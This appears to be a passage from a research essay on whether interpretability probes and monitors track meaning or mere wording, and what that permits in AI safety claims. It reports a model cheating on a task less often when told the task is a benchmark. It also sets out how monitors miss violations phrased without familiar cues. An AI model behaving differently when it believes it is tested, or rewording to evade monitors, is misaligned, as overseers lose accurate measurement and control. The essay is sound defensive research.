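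The researchers then compared the two manipulations' effects inside a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For each, they subtracted the hidden state without the manipulation from the hidden state with it. Up to about layer 25, the two differences pointed in different directions, with a cosine below zero, and Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms. But one manipulation changed a sentence about ballot secrecy and the other a sentence about wall colour and lighting. Different words would produce different early states even if the model had no notion of acceptance or expertise. Ruling this out would require expressing each kind of pressure in many wordings and checking that the difference remains, as in a cue swap. The researchers describe their hidden-state analysis as ongoing.

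*Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the reverse pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement with a single user and agreement with a group shifted the hidden states in similar directions, which the paper interprets as a shared "compliance subspace". But both were compared with a neutral prompt, so anything the two kinds of pressure share, including the mere presence of a disagreeing opinion, would make the directions similar. The neutral controls in the search for moral heads had a similar problem.

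Bito and colleagues' most suggestive result about cues comes from prompts describing past meetings in which the group followed a speaker who wore green. A different speaker, in green or yellow, then stated a preference. Three of the six models followed the speaker in green more often, one did the opposite, and two followed neither. This is weak evidence, because there were few models and their results were uneven. But green shirts don't normally signal influence, so any model that responds to them has learned a new cue for status within a single prompt. A model would have to learn a cue in a similar way for a courtroom variable to become active at "the Bench Captain".

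## What a mixed finding permits in claims about safety

Developers use probes to flag harmful requests, and researchers use them to find out whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. A probe is useful for either purpose only if it tracks more than wording. Two studies found that standard probes often track little besides wording, but this doesn't show that the models lack more abstract representations.

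Wang and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of seven open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On new prompts from the training datasets, the probes were right more than 98 percent of the time. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests not used in training, they recognised at most 43 percent, and in one case none.

The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these new prompts as harmless and still classified the rest as malicious. One caption in the paper describes the accuracy on these prompts as high, which would be true only under the original "malicious" labels. Rephrasing the harmless prompts so that they no longer read like the malicious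 ones raised accuracy to between 83 and 100 percent. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right on 84 to 100 percent of the original prompts.

Wang and colleagues also compared layers and concluded that all of them fail in the same way, though the deeper layers did somewhat better in their tests. Probes on the first layer recognised 23 to 33 percent of the requests in AdvBench, those on a middle layer 32 to 46 percent, and those on the last layer 34 to 43 percent. In each of the three models tested, the middle and last layers scored 8 to 18 points higher than the first. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so these figures depend on each probe's threshold and don't measure how well a layer could rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

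The probes' failure is evidence of what the probes used, but much weaker evidence of what the models have available, so it does not show that the models lack a context variable. The same limit applies to the probes for correct answers that Cho and colleagues trained on a single set of questions.

Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the probes are at fault, because three of the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time when asked directly whether a request was harmful. They are probably right, but this test used the original datasets, where alarming words are still a good guide to harm. Asking the models about the bread recipe would have been more informative.

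### A better probe, or another shortcut

The work on harmful requests lacks a probe that finds the context variable once its training data are better, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* seems to provide one. The study trains two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using four groups of prompts that cross purpose with format. The standard probe is trained on ordinary benchmark questions and chat messages, and the paired probe is trained on all four groups. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation.

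| Purpose | Format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Template | Three benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Free text | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use | Free text | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use | Template | ShareGPT messages that another model rewrote as test questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

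The standard probe's output depends on the template. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone without a template had almost no effect on it, so formality alone does not explain the result. The drop from 94.5 to 7.2 percent therefore looks like evidence that the hidden state also encodes the prompt's purpose.

However, all the ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, directly or through a rewrite, and none of the evaluation prompts do. A probe that learned the typical subject matter of ShareGPT, plus a few patterns in the rewriting model's output, could produce the same figures. The study tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same pool of prompts, so the test would not have caught such a shortcut.

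The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. The study used only the first line of each dialogue, without the question that turns it into a test. These lines contain hardly anything to indicate an evaluation, yet the probe classified every one as an evaluation, so it had probably learned to identify the dataset.

Even the 94.5 percent is open to question. The label "ordinary use" records where the text came from, which the model cannot know. Someone who received a question with four lettered options would reasonably guess that it was a test, even if it came from ordinary use. A probe that tracked apparent purpose perfectly might therefore give the same answer as one that tracked templates.

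To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to leave whole sources out of training, for example by testing the probe on a different benchmark and a different collection of chats. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did something close to this when they trained probes on separate pairs of prompts and tested them on the same four groups in ten Gemma models. At the best layer of each model, the AUC was 0.63 to 0.75, above chance but far below the paired probe's near-perfect results. Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates these figures. The models' own answers about whether a prompt was a test did no better, with an AUC of 0.62 for the best of 32 runs.

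### What else the work on evaluation awareness found

The score of such a probe depends heavily on how the experimenter words the training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) kept the task text identical and varied only the framing around it, using six ways of announcing a test and six of suggesting ordinary use. Across the 36 combinations, the correlation between probe score and model size in four Qwen models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. A researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of tests or less aware of them, depending on the framing used. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variation in the score.

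Noël also checked the dataset researchers usually use to score these probes. Word counts alone separated its test prompts from its ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. This weakens a result from Nayan and colleagues, who rewrote prompts from the same dataset. Their rewrites cut one Gemma model's accuracy from 58 to 34 percent, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They infer that the representation survives when the behaviour breaks down. But the rewrites in this experiment added a preface or a closing instruction and left the original question in place, so the words that separate the two classes were still there. Noël criticises only the measuring instrument and takes no position on whether models represent being tested.

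Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what probes detect with what models write. In six models, a probe separated tests from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, but its score hardly predicted whether the model mentioned being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Low correlations were likely anyway, because at least 94 percent of the outputs contained no such mention, and with so few positive cases even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.4. Still, random directions did about as well as the probe in most of the models. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of four models increased mentions of being tested, so the direction has some influence on what the models write.

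Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, made the most direct attempt to act on both the cues and the internal state. They took 200 prompts that six small models classified as tests and tried to change the classification. Rewording the prompt to remove typical test features worked in 48 percent of cases, shifting the hidden states worked in 27 percent, and doing both worked in 71 percent. If the two methods had succeeded independently, we would expect about 62 percent. The result is consistent with there being both a direct and a mediated route, but also with a single route that each method only partly suppresses.

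In the same study, models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave format or artificial-looking details as their reason for over 90 percent of classifications. In the larger models, of up to 14 billion, this share fell to around 60 percent, and inference about the prompt's purpose or memory of a benchmark was the stated reason for about 35 percent. These figures are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may differ from the computation behind its answer, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge.

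The evidence on tests is mixed. Format explains a large part of what probes and models pick up, but some internal state beyond format probably has an effect too. Whether this evidence supports a developer's claim about safety depends on what the developer is claiming.

### "The model has norm N"

Suppose N is the norm against helping people cause harm. To support the claim, the evidence has to reach the norm grade. It must show that some state or structure distinguishes what N permits from what it forbids when the topic is the same, including for kinds of harm that the researcher did not use to find that state or structure. It must also show that the state or structure influences conduct by the mediated route. The claim can still hold if alarming words also trigger refusal directly.

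Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested whether probes can distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, such as adapting a malicious program for an attack, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing the program after an attack. In five models, probes trained on obviously harmful and obviously harmless requests had an AUC of at least 0.996 on such requests. On 70 matched pairs, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, so the probes were mostly detecting the topic.

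Probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs themselves did much better, with an AUC of 0.98 or more in the three models tested. However, a word-count classifier with the same training reached 0.955, and adding the hidden states to it brought no measurable improvement. The pairs share a topic, but harmful and legitimate requests still tend to use different verbs, so the probes' high scores do not establish that the models represent the difference between attack and defence.

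A mixed finding usually shows that the model has a variable at the topic or situation grade and that this variable has some effect on the output. It leaves open whether the variable is connected to what N calls for. In the study of 14 models, for instance, the attention heads behind moral verdicts also responded to bad luck. The opposite claim, that the model has only word associations, is just as unsupported, because the word-cue detectors would be present whether or not the network had built something from them.

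### "The monitor will detect violations in new wording"

For this claim, the state that the monitor reads has to reach at least the situation grade. The model need not use that state, because the monitor can read information that the model ignores. The researcher has to test how the monitor's score depends on the familiar cues and show that enough of the score remains when they are absent. Evidence that the model also acts on the state is still valuable, because if the state plays no part in producing violations, a violation can occur without it.

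Imagine a monitor that catches 95 percent of violations with familiar cues and 40 percent of those without. If s is the share of violations that contain the cues, it catches

0.95s + 0.40(1 − s)

of them overall. When nine in ten violations contain the cues, this is 0.855 + 0.04, or 89.5 percent. When only one in ten does, it is 0.095 + 0.36, or 45.5 percent. The monitor is the same in both cases, and so is its transfer score G, yet the developer could truthfully report either figure. To promise a rate of 80 percent, the developer would need to know that at least 73 percent of violations contain the cues.

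That share is hard to learn from experience, because the monitor's log contains only the violations it catches, and it catches more of those with familiar cues. If half of all violations contain familiar cues, the monitor catches 95 percent of that half and 40 percent of the other, or 67.5 percent overall. About 70 percent of the violations in its log then contain the cues, so a developer who estimated s from the log would predict a catch rate of 79 percent. People who want to avoid detection will also change their wording, and if they drop every familiar cue, the catch rate falls to 40 percent.

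Real probes show gaps of this size. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"). In four models, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they used information beyond the words. On OR-Bench, a second set by other authors, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. A threshold that caught 90 percent of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent in OR-Bench.

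A monitor can also fail by flagging too many harmless requests. At their original thresholds, Schwarz's probes caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests in the matched pairs, but they also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. Other types of probe with the same training blocked at most 21 percent of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. The blocking problem did not appear on XSTest, where the original probes flagged about 1 percent of harmless prompts or fewer. A claim about new wording therefore needs both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for harmless requests on the same topics.

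### "The behaviour will hold when cues are missing or misleading"

When word cues are missing, the behaviour depends on a situation-grade context variable that is active without them, and on a mediated route strong enough to produce the behaviour by itself. When cues mislead, the direct route must also be weak. A mixed finding shows that both routes exist, often without a measurement of either one's strength, and their strengths on the researcher's prompts may not carry over to other prompts. A safety claim needs tests of the behaviour itself, on prompts where cue and situation conflict.

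Evaluation awareness complicates such tests, because a test may contain a cue that reveals it is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes that someone is testing it. Anthropic asks its Claude models for this kind of consistency, so a sentence that announces a test, like a cue swap, should not change their behaviour.

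Saying that a task is part of a benchmark changes the behaviour of at least one recent model. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This is one task, chosen because the model cheats on it, but someone who measured only the version with the extra line would badly misjudge how Fable 5.2 behaves without it.

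Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report a different pattern in work at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for did have an effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions. The two results may be compatible, since the line given to Fable 5.2 also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, a model's performance depends more on what it thinks the examiners want than on whether it recognizes a test, and a probe for test recognition could miss this.

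Probe results can also fail to match behaviour. Across 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model's hidden states separated tests from ordinary use and how well the model itself could tell them apart. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. As cheema points out, the company says little about whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, we can't estimate how the model will behave outside tests, even if its internal state is measured well.

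### "Editing one component will remove the behaviour"

To claim that an edit removes a behaviour, we need evidence that every route that can produce the behaviour passes through the edited component. In the toy network, switching off the courtroom variable leaves the direct route from "Your Honor" intact, and deleting the detector for "Your Honor" leaves "plaintiff" and "counsel" able to activate the variable. We can roughly predict how far an edit will reach from the component's grade. An edit to a word detector affects prompts with that word, while an edit to a context variable affects many wordings but not the routes that bypass the variable.

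Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama 3.1 8B, from weapons to employment scams, and deleted all 55 resulting directions at once from five of the model's layers. On 100 harmful requests, the share of safe replies went from 89 to 91 percent. The share should have dropped sharply if the model's refusals had depended on those directions, and most of the harmful replies should have disappeared if those replies had depended on them, but neither happened.

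One reason may be that the information was also present elsewhere. When Shah and colleagues deleted the first direction for a kind of harm and trained a new probe, the new probe was also highly accurate. Some of the original probes may also have tracked little that was relevant, since words such as "say", "top" and "stopped" activated the probe for employment scams.

Pushing the hidden states away from the main harm direction, instead of deleting it, did reduce the success rate of an automated attack, from 94 to 50 percent. Steering with a component can therefore change a behaviour that does not depend on it, so a successful steering experiment is good evidence of influence but doesn't show that removing the component would remove the behaviour.

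A mixed finding counts against this claim because it implies at least two routes to the behaviour. To defend the claim, a developer would have to make the edit and then test for the behaviour under several families of cues, including some not used to find the component. It would also be sensible to check whether further training brings the behaviour back.

### Whether to find mixed evidence reassuring

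A mixed finding gives reasonable grounds for some reassurance. A model with a context variable has a basis for acting well in cases that no list of words covers, and the probes that beat text classifiers on XSTest show that at least part of this information is readable. Because familiar wording is common in practice, a monitor that depends on it may stop most careless misuse, and a developer can combine it with other safeguards. Having two routes may also be safer than having one, since the cue might still trigger the right behaviour when the context variable fails.

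This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the two routes share their inputs. A prompt without familiar cues may leave both inactive. If the cues are misleading, the direct route can cause the failure even though the variable is correct.

The broader objection is that a good average can give people false confidence about the cases that matter most. The catch rate of 89.5 percent applies when most violations resemble those in the training data. But the most dangerous misuse is likely to come from people who choose their words carefully, and a new setting may have its own vocabulary. The relevant figure for such cases is 40 percent, and a developer who hears that the monitor "partly understands" violations may not ask for that figure.

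Mixed evidence should also affect readers differently depending on what they believed before. It should raise their confidence in the model if they thought it had only word associations, and lower it if they had taken 98 percent accuracy as proof of understanding. In deployment decisions, the objection to relying on mixed evidence seems to me stronger where a single missed case could be serious or users have a reason to evade the monitor. Where errors do little harm and the wording is stable, mixed evidence can justify going ahead, provided someone keeps checking whether the wording has changed.

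### Reporting a mixed result

Much of the danger lies in single numbers and in words such as "understands". A report on the invented monitor could instead give the rates separately, state what they imply under different conditions, and name the tests that are still missing:

> The monitor caught 95 percent of 400 violations with familiar cues and 40 percent of 200 violations without them. We expect it to catch about 90 percent of real violations if nine in ten contain familiar cues, but only about 46 percent if one in ten does. We do not know the real proportion, and our logs probably overstate it. The monitor wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary requests, but we have not measured false alarms on legitimate requests about the same topics as the violations. The state it reads stays partly stable when the wording changes. Patching that state changes some of the model's replies, but other influences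 on the replies bypass it. These results do not show that the model has a norm against such violations, that it will behave well without familiar cues, or that removing this state would change its conduct.
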